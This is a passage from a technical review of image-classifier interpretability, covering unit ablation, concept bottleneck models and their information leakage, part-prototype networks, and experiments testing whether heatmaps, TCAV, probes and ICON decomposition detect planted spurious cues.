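The result matters less for parts than it may seem, because they measured selectivity for categories and, as they say, didn't test selectivity for features. Two of CIFAR-10's categories, cars and trucks, regularly show wheels. A perfect wheel unit that averages 8 for both and 0 for the other eight categories has a selectivity of (8 − 0.89)/(8 + 0.89), or 0.80. A unit that responds only to a particular kind of car background would score higher.

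Zhou and colleagues replied that overall accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. When they removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet that recognises 365 kinds of scene, overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms. The two findings are compatible because a loss of 23 points in one of 365 categories lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

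For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one category by over 10 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. Selective units mattered more than unselective ones for accuracy on the worst-hit category, but less for overall accuracy.

Picking the worst-hit category can produce a false positive, because with 365 categories, removing any unit will make the network misclassify a few more photographs in some category by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random mixtures of units, which are subject to the same chance. The worst losses from removing single units were clearly larger. Given how well a unit matched each Network Dissection concept, a simple program could also predict which of the 365 scenes would suffer most from its removal. It was right for 39% of the units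 in networks it wasn't trained on.

Most of these cases again concern objects in scenes, but one in the paper concerns parts of objects. The researchers removed a unit that responds to wheels from an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, and the three categories that lost the most accuracy all have wheels as an important part. We would expect this result if the network recognises vehicles partly by their wheels, but it comes from only one unit, which the researchers chose as an illustration.

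*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes some units that matter for most categories, some that matter for a few, and some whose removal makes no difference.

### Newer networks and newer labels

PASCAL-Part covers a small number of everyday objects, and better labels now exist. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) describes part annotations for ImageNet itself. These cover all 1,000 categories, with 3,308 object-part combinations on about 100,000 photographs, according to the comparison of part datasets in *PARTONOMY* (2025). The earlier PartImageNet covers 158 kinds of object. Researchers could use these labels to repeat the 2016 study on whole photographs, including the backgrounds.

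Nobody seems to have published a full repeat on a current convolutional network. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) came closest to a new count in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*. They applied Network Dissection to three networks trained on ImageNet, using the older Broden labels and the 4% threshold.

| Network | Units | Units that match an object | Units that match a part | Different parts matched |
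|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 512 | 169 | 48 | 14 |
| Inception-v3 | 2,048 | 394 | 13 | 5 |
| EfficientNet | 1,280 | 155 | 28 | 11 |

In all three networks, units that match whole objects far outnumber those that match parts, although one might expect more part units than in a scene network because these networks name objects. In Inception-v3, fewer than one unit in a hundred matches a part. This doesn't rule out assembly from parts. If the network assembles objects in its middle layers, as in Olah and colleagues' car circuit, the part units should be in earlier layers than those counted here. The ceiling on IoU described earlier also applies to small parts here.

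Doumanoglou and colleagues also searched for mixtures of units that behave like detectors. When they used as many mixtures as units, the number of different parts detected rose from 5 to 15 in Inception-v3 and from 11 to 14 in EfficientNet. In VGG-16, 267 of the 512 mixtures matched a part, but they still covered only 14 different parts. Counting single units therefore misses some parts, though even the mixtures cover a small fraction of the 234 parts in Broden.

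A part may be decodable even when no single unit or simple mixture of units represents it. *HOLMES* (2024) reports part detectors built for convolutional classifiers. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.9 on the PASCAL-Part categories and somewhat less on 81 ImageNet categories. Such detectors learn from examples of the parts, so their accuracy doesn't show whether the classifier uses the same information.

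*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) describes a removal test that starts from a part in a photograph instead of a unit's label. The experimenters outlined the tail in one photograph of a Birman cat and ranked the last layer's units by how strongly they were tied to that area. They then set the top-ranked units to zero in every test photograph of a Birman, and the probability of "Birman" changed in the order that the ranking predicted. The classifier clearly depends on those units, but it is less clear that it depends on tails. A unit that responds to long pale fur would rank highly in the tail area of one photograph and respond to the cat's back in the next.

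*AtomEx* (2026) has better controls, though it studies a vision transformer. It compares groups of the model's features with the PartImageNet++ part outlines for beagles and school buses. One control pairs the feature groups from one photograph with the part outlines from another photograph of the same category. If a group matches "head" only because beagles' heads tend to be near the top of the picture, it will match the outline from the other photograph about as well. The same control would have shown how much of a first-layer unit's 43.1% on cow torsos came from torsos' usual position in the picture.

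## Whether training on named parts makes a network use them

Researchers can also train networks on the part labels they use to inspect finished ones. If they want a classifier to recognise birds by their wings and beaks, they can train one layer to score those parts and compute the species from the scores. This doesn't ensure that the classifier uses the parts, because training rewards only correct scores, and a wing score can be correct without depending on the wing.

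### One number for each attribute

The usual design comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). A network $g$ turns an image $x$ into one score per named attribute, and a second, smaller model $f$ computes the category from those scores alone, so the answer is $f(g(x))$. (The literature calls the attributes "concepts".) In joint training, both models learn together by minimising

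$$\sum_i\Bigl[L_Y\bigl(f(g(x_i)),\,y_i\bigr)+\lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}\bigl(g_j(x_i),\,c_{ij}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $L_Y$ penalises wrong categories, $L_{C_j}$ penalises wrong scores for attribute $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the attributes count. In sequential training, $g$ learns the attributes first and $f$ then learns from its scores. In independent training, $f$ learns from the attribute labels that people supplied and receives the scores from $g$ only at test time.

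Koh and colleagues tested the design on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colours and beak shapes. The labellers often disagreed, so the researchers took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow got that label.

| Training | Wrong species | Wrong attributes |
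|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint, $\lambda=0.01$ | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 17.5% | not trained on them |

Joint training lowered species accuracy by only 2.4 points. The design also lets a person overwrite a wrong score and see how the answer changes. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with the true labels, the bird models improved substantially, but only after they corrected several groups of attributes.

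They also pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training and reshuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the birds and the joint model 48.2%. Training on attributes therefore reduced the reliance on background but left a good deal of it. This is because many species share an attribute, so it appears against many backgrounds, but not equally often against all of them.

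### Does the wing score depend on the wing?

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) made heatmaps of the pixels that influenced each attribute score. The heatmap for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the one for "leg colour" missed the leg. This happened with both independent and joint training. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports the same problem on CUB whatever the training method.

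Margeloiu and colleagues warned that heatmaps may be poorly suited to this job, so altering the photograph is a better test. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) blurred the part that an attribute names and measured the change in the attribute's score. They tested a concept embedding model, a popular variant that computes a score for each attribute and also passes a list of numbers for each one to $f$. On a scale from 0 to 1, blurring the named part lowered the score by 0.034 on average, and blurring an unrelated part lowered it by 0.031. Yet blurring the named part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, so the model depended on what was under the blur even though the score named after that part barely changed.

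The majority vote explains much of this. A crow whose wings are hidden behind a branch still has the label "black wings", so $g$ can predict that label correctly only by recognising the crow from other evidence. Saralajew and colleagues found that the species-level labels agree with the original labels for individual photographs on only about 82% of attributes. A model that followed the visible evidence perfectly would therefore score about 82% on the standard test. The tested models scored about 95%, which suggests they infer attributes from the species. Only one online worker labelled each photograph, so the original labels are noisy, but restricting the comparison to labels the workers were sure of raised the agreement only to 84%.

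To see which part of the image each score came from, the researchers built a version on BagNet-33, in which each score depended on a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels. With species-level labels, the deciding patch was near the head for 80% of the head attributes, but near the body for only 18% of the body attributes. Scores for bodies, wings and tails mostly came from the head, which is the best clue to the species. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% for heads and 46% for bodies, but only 8% for tails and 4% for legs. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) had argued that species-level labels were part of the problem and that labels for each image could help.

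*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared six kinds of bottleneck model, all built on ResNet-50. One test used artificial pictures of birds with one attribute replaced by another. The models detected the new attribute in 28–34% of cases, which is below chance, and recognised that the old one was gone in 50–61%. They had apparently memorised which attributes go together in each species.

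Alshami and colleagues also measured what share of each attribute's heatmap fell inside the outline of the correct part. With one common heatmap method, the average was 26–40% on CUB and only 6–7% on PASCAL-Part. The PASCAL-Part figure is hard to interpret because many of the parts are small, and a heatmap spread evenly over the picture would score the part's share of the picture's area. Another heatmap method gave 53–68% on CUB, so the results also depend on the method.

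### Two birds with the same attributes

A score may also contain more information than its name suggests. Suppose two species, A and B, both have black wings, and the network gives "black wings" a score of 0.9 for every A and 0.7 for every B. Any score above 0.5 counts as "yes", so the attribute accuracy is 100%. The model $f$ then computes $10\times(\text{score}-0.8)$ and answers A if the result is positive and B if it is negative.

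| | Species A | Species B |
|---|---|---|
| True label for "black wings" | 1 | 1 |
| Score | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Result from the score | +1, answer A | −1, answer B |
| Result after rounding the score to 1 | +2, answer A | +2, answer A |

The classifier names every bird correctly, although the attribute can't distinguish the two species. Researchers call this leakage. It also means that correcting a score can cause an error. If someone sees that the wings in a photograph of B are black and raises the score from 0.7 to 1, the answer changes from right to wrong.

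Joint training encourages this. With the usual loss, $-\ln(\text{score})$, lowering B's score from 0.9 to 0.7 raises the attribute penalty by 0.25, which becomes 0.0025 after multiplying by $\lambda=0.01$. If the result in the table is the log-odds of A, the species penalty falls from 0.69, the value for a coin toss, to 0.31, a drop about 150 times as large as the weighted rise in the attribute penalty.

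Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define this kind of leakage as information about the category in the predicted attribute beyond what the true attribute contains. Alshami and colleagues measure it for each attribute as

$$\max\left(0,\;\frac{I(\hat c;y)-I(c;y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here $\hat c$ is the score, $c$ the true label and $y$ the category. $I$ is the information that one variable gives about another, and $H(y)$ is the information needed to identify the category. If the two birds are equally common, the true label gives 0 bits about the species and the score gives 1 bit, the full amount needed to identify it, so the leakage is 1, the maximum. Parisini and colleagues distinguish this from leakage between attributes, such as when the score for "black wings" contains information about the shape of the beak.

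Margeloiu and colleagues found leakage in models that grade arthritis from knee x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3. Each model could use only one of ten medical attributes. The jointly trained models had typical errors of 0.44 to 0.50, while models given the true value of the same attribute had errors of 0.59 to 0.80. Models trained sequentially or independently had errors much closer to those of the true-value models, so the researchers suspected that joint training caused the leakage.

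Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to score handwritten digits for "is a 4" and "is a 5", using data that contained no 4s or 5s. They then froze it and trained a second model to tell odd digits from even ones using just those two scores. The correct answer to both questions was "no" for every image, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. A score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", and this distance varies with the shape of the digit even when the answer is "no".

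### How much accuracy the names can explain

PartImageNet is the clearest example involving object parts. Its 158 categories share just 40 part labels, so many categories have the same list of parts. Alshami and colleagues found that a classifier given the true list reaches only about 12% accuracy. They compared "hard" models, which pass only yes or no to $f$, with "soft" models, which pass graded scores or lists of numbers.

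| Model | PartImageNet | PASCAL-Part | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hard models | 9–10% | 52–70% | 72–73% |
| Three soft models | 71–75% | 80–83% | 70–74% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 77% | 89% | 73% |

On PartImageNet, all six models got at least 98% of the parts right. The soft models' category accuracy must come mostly from something other than which parts are present. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as accuracy beyond the best possible with the true attributes. By that definition, leakage here would be roughly 60 points. Some of the extra information may still be about the parts. For instance, a graded "head" score could vary with the shape of the head, which would be a sensible way to tell animals apart. It could equally vary with the background, and the accuracy figures don't show which.

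On CUB, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the attribute labels for individual photographs, and the best reached 37.5% accuracy. They treat this as a rough reference rather than a ceiling, because the labels are noisy and an image can show more about an attribute than a "yes" or "no" label records. To find the source of accuracy beyond this level, they trained networks only on the attributes, froze the resulting attribute scores and fitted a simple classifier to them.

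| Network | Region behind each response | Attribute accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 by 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 by 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 by 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Most of the drop comes with the first restriction, which lowers species accuracy by 29 points but attribute accuracy by only 5. This suggests much of the information about species in the ResNet-50 scores came from outside the relevant patch. The comparison is imperfect, since a BagNet differs from a ResNet-50 in more than its receptive field, and a wing may not fit into 33 pixels. Adding joint training to BagNet-33 raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% and lowered attribute accuracy from 90% to 71%, as we would expect if joint training put more information about species into the scores.

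### Closing the leak

The obvious remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before $f$ receives it. In the example with the two birds, this removes the leak completely. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes artificial tasks in which the attributes contain no information about the category. Rounding lowered accuracy on these tasks to nearly 50%, as it should have. On PartImageNet, however, a hard bottleneck, which passes on only rounded scores, reduced accuracy by more than 60 points.

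Rounding the scores to yes or no also doesn't help if the pattern of answers identifies the category. On CUB, each species has its own combination of attributes, so a network that recognises the species can produce the whole combination, including the attributes of legs hidden from view. When Saralajew and colleagues rounded the scores of a jointly trained model with species-level labels, the accuracy of a species classifier fitted to them fell only from 69.0% to 68.5%. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no features can together preserve a lot of information about an image.

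Another approach gives the extra information its own place. Mahinpei and colleagues added an unnamed unit for an attribute missing from the list, but training didn't reliably put that attribute there, and the named units still leaked. Others add a side channel, a direct route from the image to the category. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) points out that this restores accuracy but gives up the ability to explain and correct the answer through the attributes.

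Saralajew and colleagues report that Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage may be necessary for a model to be both accurate and open to correction when its list of attributes is incomplete. PartImageNet supports the point about accuracy, because its 40 part labels could not separate its 158 categories without leakage. But when a model relies on leakage, the list of parts no longer explains its answer, and designers would do better to lengthen the list if they can afford the labels.

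A low leakage score can mislead as well. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an ordinary concept bottleneck had a leakage score of 0.052 and an energy-based variant only 0.002. The variant scored low because it predicts the category from the image instead of from its attributes, so nothing needed to leak through them. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) checks for leakage more directly by shuffling the attribute labels among the training images. The shuffled labels contain no useful information about the category, so any accuracy above chance must come from leakage. The paper's own model passed this check, while a model that takes graded attribute scores from an image-and-text network leaked strongly.

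### Matching parts to stored patches

Attribute labels are expensive, and part-prototype networks don't need them. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced one such network, ProtoPNet, which is trained only on species labels and explains each classification by showing similar patches from its training photographs.

1. Convolutional layers turn the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 positions, with a list of numbers at each.
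2. The network stores ten such lists, called prototypes, for every species. At each position, it computes the squared distance $d^2$ to each prototype and converts it into a similarity, $\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant.
3. It keeps each prototype's highest similarity anywhere in the grid.
4. The score for a species is a weighted sum of these similarities.

During training, one penalty pulls each photograph toward some prototype of its own species, and another pushes it away from those of other species. The network then replaces each prototype with the nearest list of numbers from a training photograph of that species, so that people can see a picture of it. For one red-bellied woodpecker, the head matched a stored head with a similarity of 6.5, and the wing matched a stored wing with a similarity of 4.4. On cropped CUB photographs, accuracy ranged from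 3.5 percentage points below that of the corresponding ordinary network to 2.9 points above it.

Prototypes can match the parts that designers hope for. In *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes* (2019), one prototype matched the wheels of both pickups and sports cars. When the network was given an image of a forklift, a vehicle type not in its training data, this prototype provided the strongest evidence that the image showed a vehicle. In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) found that prototypes usually repeat one another, and proposed clustering the features of a large pretrained network to get more distinct parts.

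The explanation works only if the image regions that the network scores as similar also look similar to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, ran two tests of this. In the first, they tried to make a prototype match the wrong place by adding noise too faint for people to notice, changing each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. For example, a stored picture of a bird's head could be made to match a bird's stomach. They could move at least one of the five best matches in 99.5% of 200 correctly classified photographs for a ResNet-18 version of the network, and in 93% for a ResNet-34 version.

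Carefully designed noise can fool nearly any network, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary photographs. The second experiment is more realistic. Hoffmann and colleagues picked half of the species at random and compressed their training photographs as low-quality JPEG files, a change that people barely notice. When they removed the compression from the test photographs, the similarities dropped sharply, and the ResNet-18 version's accuracy fell from 80% to 45%. The compression had become an unintended cue for half of the species, but the explanation still showed a matching pair of heads, which gave readers no reason to suspect the file format.

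The fixes for the two problems had very different effects on accuracy. Training on noisy images cut the success rate of the first attack from 99.5% to 34%, but lowered accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3%. Compressing a random half of the training images, regardless of species, restored accuracy on uncompressed photographs to 76%, although some erratic similarities remained.

The box that the network draws around a matching head shows where the match lies on the grid, but not which pixels produced it. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, point out that in existing part-prototype networks, the response at one grid position depends on the entire image. They limit the receptive field, the area of the image that each response depends on, as BagNet does.

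### Tying each unit to one part

Designers can also work on the units themselves, again without part labels. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) adds a penalty that pushes each unit in the upper layers toward a single part of one category. The version in *Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks* (2018) compares a unit's feature maps $X$ with a set of templates $T$. For a map of $L$ by $L$ positions, there are $L^2$ templates with a single peak, one for each position, and one empty template for images without the object. The penalty is

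$$-\sum_{T}p(T)\sum_{x}p(x\mid T)\log\frac{p(x\mid T)}{p(x)}$$

This loss is the negative mutual information between maps and templates. It is lowest when each map clearly fits one template, so the unit should respond in one place if the object is present and nowhere if it isn't. In the published pictures, most of these units responded to a particular part, such as an animal's head, whereas units in ordinary networks usually had no clear meaning.

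The formula favors one compact response in images of one category, but it doesn't require that response to fall on a part of the object. A unit that responded to the feeder beside every hummingbird would satisfy it as well as a beak unit. The penalty also discourages categories from sharing units, because a unit assigned to cars must not respond to bicycles, even though both have wheels. The 2017 paper defers units for shared parts to future work.

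### What a correct name guarantees

In a strict bottleneck, the answer depends only on the named scores, so anyone can work out how much the "black wings" score contributed to "crow". This is very hard to do for a wing detector inside an ordinary network. High attribute accuracy shows that the scores match the labels on photographs like those in the test set, but the network may still compute the "black wings" score from something other than the wing. To test whether it uses the wing, someone has to blur the wing or change its colour and check that this score changes while the others don't.

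Even a bottleneck that passed every such test would still be a loose-parts classifier, because it has one number for wheels and one for windows, and neither encodes position. ProtoPNet also discards position, keeping only the score of the best match for each prototype. Designers who want wheels to count only when they are below windows have to add that relation as a separate attribute and include training photographs where both parts are present but the wheels are not below the windows.

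## Whether inspection finds a cue nobody suspected

Blurring a wing, cutting out a copyright tag and recompressing a photograph each test a cue that someone already thought of. The searches of ordinary ImageNet models found hundreds of cues, but nobody can count the ones they missed, because no complete list exists.

Researchers test whether inspection can find an unsuspected cue by planting one. They add a mark to the training images of one category, train a classifier on them and confirm that it relies on the mark. An inspector who hasn't been told about the mark then examines the classifier, and the researchers check whether the inspector finds it. Inspecting classifiers trained without the mark shows how often the same method raises a false alarm. Planted cues are usually stronger and cruder than natural ones, so a method that misses them will probably miss subtler cues too.

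### A hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three cues: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. They trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50 on three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and telling ten dog breeds apart. In the bone-age task, for example, the tag appeared on X-rays of children before puberty.

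To confirm that a network relied on a cue, they took images that it did not assign to the marked category $j$, added the cue, and measured how often the answer changed to $j$:

$$\Pr\bigl(\text{answer with cue}=j \;\big|\; \text{answer without cue}\neq j\bigr)$$

A network counted as cue-reliant if this exceeded 0.85, and as clean if it stayed below 0.1 for every cue and category.

They tested three kinds of explanation:

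- Heatmaps mark the pixels that influence an answer. The researchers computed them in four ways.
- TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the inspector chooses and illustrates with example images.
- Influence ranking sorts the training images by how much the network's error on a test image would change without them.

The table shows how closely the heatmaps for tagged images matched an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag. A score of 1 means the two are identical, and Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity.

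| Heatmap method | Bone age, cue-reliant | Bone age, clean | Dogs, cue-reliant | Dogs, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also tended to highlight it when the network didn't. On the dog photographs, the clean network's plain gradient heatmaps matched the tag slightly better than the cue-reliant network's did. An inspector who saw a bright tag in those heatmaps would learn almost nothing about whether the network used it.

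An inspector who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' heatmaps for such images and concluded that they gave no useful warning, but the figures are hard to interpret. For bone age, three of the methods gave similarities of 0.35 to 0.39, which counts as weak, so the heatmaps did differ. But two clean networks trained from different random starting weights would also give somewhat different heatmaps, and no heatmap can highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

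None of the four heatmap methods let the inspector identify the blurred background as a cue, even when the inspector knew about the blur. This makes sense because a heatmap only shows where the influential pixels are. If it highlights the background, the network could be responding to the blur or to whatever is in the background.

TCAV flagged the tag and the stripes when the inspector included them among the concepts to test, but it did poorly on the blur. When the inspector tested only what a radiologist would examine, such as the finger joints and the wrist, the scores of the cue-reliant and clean networks did not detectably differ. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. Influence ranking put more marked training images near the top when the network relied on the mark, but only if the inspector started from a marked test image.

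Adebayo and colleagues also gave the explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One group received a warning about possible unintended cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Clean, no warning | Clean, warning | Cue-reliant, no warning | Cue-reliant, warning |
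|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the answers | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the TCAV scores rejected the cue-reliant classifier. Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or TCAV scores still rated it one point below the clean classifier, so the explanations helped a little. But they rated it a 3, the middle of the scale, which would hardly stop anyone from using it.

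### Traces that people can't see

People might be overlooking evidence of the cue in the explanations. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) tested this by replacing the human inspector with a trained program.

The first objection was to the similarity scale. In a test with invented heatmaps, a perfect heatmap scored 1.000 for a known stripe, but pure noise scored 0.965. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between two images of random noise, so the meaning of a score evidently depends on the images. The scale also can't compare a heatmap with a list of influential training images.

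Cardozo and colleagues therefore trained a separate classifier, the judge, to predict from a single explanation whether a cue-reliant network had produced it.

1. They trained 100 cue-reliant and 100 clean networks to name simple computer-generated shapes. The cue was a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image.
2. They trained the judge on explanations from 70 networks of each type.
3. They measured its accuracy on explanations from the other 30 of each type. Guessing would give 50%.

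The method has a basis in information theory. If the judge were as good as possible, its average loss in bits would be

$$1-D_{\mathrm{JS}}(E_{\text{reliant}},\,E_{\text{clean}})$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two types of network produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 if their explanations never overlap. Real judges often fell short of this ideal, so the researchers reported accuracy instead. The table gives it in per cent for two collections of shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. "Concepts" stands for a method that reads named properties from the network's layers.

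| Cue | Heatmaps, dSprites | Influence, dSprites | Concepts, dSprites | Heatmaps, 3dshapes | Influence, 3dshapes | Concepts, 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9 | 88.7 | 71.5 | 100 | 67.5 | 59.5 |
| Stripe | 83.1 | 88.1 | 70.7 | 99.6 | 86.7 | 72.0 |
| Noise | 71.7 | 79.5 | 74.4 | 98.7 | 70.3 | 56.9 |

All the explanations contained some evidence of the cue. For 3dshapes, the judge was at least 98% accurate with heatmaps even when the image contained neither the cue nor the marked shape. People can see no obvious sign of the cue in those heatmaps.

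That last result is suspiciously good, because an ideal heatmap for an image with neither the cue nor the marked shape would look the same for both types of network. In the test with invented ideal heatmaps, the judge did no better than chance on such images. With the real heatmaps, it must therefore have used something other than the cue's location. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that learning a cue can change how a network processes unrelated categories. Alternatively, training on altered images may leave traces that have little to do with whether the network relies on the cue.

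The judge also had an advantage over any real inspector, because it had seen explanations from 70 networks with the same planted cue. The experiment shows that explanations can contain evidence of a hidden cue, but it doesn't provide a way to find one without such examples.

### Decodable cues and cues the answer depends on

A linear probe is a more common way to extract hidden information. It takes the list $h$ of a layer's responses to an image and computes $w\cdot h+b$, learning the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ from images that people have labelled for the presence of a cue. If the probe predicts the cue correctly in new images, the cue is decodable from that layer. Hermann and colleagues used such a probe to show that AlexNet's layers contain information about shape that has little effect on its answers.

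A concept activation vector, or CAV, is a direction $v$ in the space of the layer's responses that leads from images without a concept to images with it. Researchers take it either from the weights of a probe or from the difference between the two groups' average responses. TCAV then calculates how fast the score for category $c$ rises in that direction,

$$\nabla_h S_c(h)\cdot v$$

and reports the share of the category's images for which the result is positive. A share of one half means that the concept has no consistent effect. TCAV thus tries to measure reliance, whereas a probe measures only decodability.

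Inspection can find a cue that the classifier doesn't use. Suppose a layer has a wheel unit with response $h_1$ and a date-stamp unit with response $h_2$, each 0 or 1, and the car score is $3h_1$. A probe can read the date stamp perfectly from $h_2$, but adding or removing a stamp never changes the score.

Now suppose the inspector uses 100 photographs of cars and 100 of dogs, and 90 of the cars but only 10 of the dogs have a date stamp. The average responses are (0.9, 1) with a stamp and (0.1, 0) without one, so the difference between them gives $v=(0.8,\,1)$. The score's rate of change is 3 for the wheel unit and 0 for the stamp unit, and therefore

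$$(3,\,0)\cdot(0.8,\,1)=2.4$$

This is positive for every photograph, so TCAV reports the maximum sensitivity to a stamp that the classifier doesn't use. Even if the stamp unit didn't exist, a probe could predict the stamp from the wheel unit with 90% accuracy. Both errors occur because stamps and cars tend to appear together in the inspector's photographs.

Calculating $v$ from only photographs of cars would fix this case, because the wheel unit would then always respond with 1 and $v$ would be (0, 1). It wouldn't help if the stamp usually appeared with another cue that the classifier does use.

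### Dividing a layer's variance among named concepts

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) attributes these false alarms to testing one concept at a time. Its method tests all the concepts on a list together, as competing explanations of how a layer's responses vary from image to image.

1. The inspector labels a few hundred images for every concept on the list, and adds the correct answer for each image as one more variable.
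2. A program looks for a weighted mixture of units, $Hu$, and a weighted mixture of concepts, $Cv$, that vary together as strongly as possible. Here $H$ holds the responses and $C$ the labels for all the images, and the program maximises $\operatorname{Cov}(Hu,\,Cv)$ with $u$ and $v$ of length 1. It subtracts the pair it found and repeats the search until a new pair adds less than 1%.
3. Within each pair, it ranks the concepts by weight. The top concept gets credit for all the variance it can explain, and each later concept gets credit only for what it adds.
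4. It sums the credits over all the pairs. The shares of all the concepts plus an unexplained share equal 1.

In the date-stamp example, a layer might contain only the wheel unit. The stamp alone would explain 64% of the unit's variance, because its correlation with cars is 0.8. But "car" comes first and explains all of the variance, so none is left for the stamp to explain.

To reduce false alarms, Rane and colleagues chose a convention that gives shared credit to the strongest concept. This convention may also cause misses. If a network uses a cue that nearly always accompanies the correct answer in the inspector's images, most of the credit could go to the correct answer instead of the cue.

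Researchers tested ICON on networks that distinguish nine types of skin condition, including melanoma. They made ten versions of the training data, with the image of a microscope lens pasted into between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images, and trained a VGG-16 on each. The pasted lens raised the accuracy of the most heavily exposed network by 7.0 percentage points and that of the least exposed by 0.2. As exposure increased, the share ICON assigned to the lens at the output rose from about 0% to 43%.

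The clean network was trained on images without the mark. When the inspector's images contained it, mostly on melanomas, ICON assigned it a share of less than 1% in the last two layers, however strongly it correlated with melanoma. The linear probe's share rose with the correlation and reached 12%. The CAV scores stayed high and changed erratically. In a similar test with a timestamp that appeared in no training set, ICON again stayed below 1%, while one version of TCAV varied between 0.5% and 11% on nearly identical image sets.

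Rane and colleagues assume that the correct share for a mark absent from the network's training images is zero. This is reasonable but not certain, because an unfamiliar object can change a network's answer, as Singla and Feizi feared black boxes would.

ICON also found a real case of a cue that could be decoded from a network that didn't rely on it. The early layers of both the clean network and one trained with the mark on 40% of melanomas contained information about the lens. This information largely disappeared in the last few layers of the clean network but persisted to the output in the other. Someone who probed only an early layer could have concluded that both networks relied on the cue.

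### What the unexplained share can reveal

The 43% is a share of the output variance that the 18 supplied variables (nine marks and nine diagnoses) explain together, not of the output's total variance. In the hidden layers, these variables left about 80% or more of the variance unexplained.

ICON can't identify a concept that isn't on its list, so a cue nobody suspected would appear only in the unexplained share. That share also includes everything else the inspector left off the list and any listed concept that the layer encodes non-linearly. If four fifths of a layer is normally unexplained, one more missing cue won't stand out.

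A long list can partly make up for this, because it can reveal a cue that nobody specifically suspected, as long as the cue is on the list. In another experiment, Rane and colleagues trained a three-dimensional convolutional network to recognise binge drinkers from brain scans. Its accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the 30 concepts they supplied, ranging from blood pressure to the position of the scanner table, ICON gave sex the largest share at the output. When they retrained the network on data in which men and women were equally likely to be binge drinkers, accuracy fell to 53.3%.

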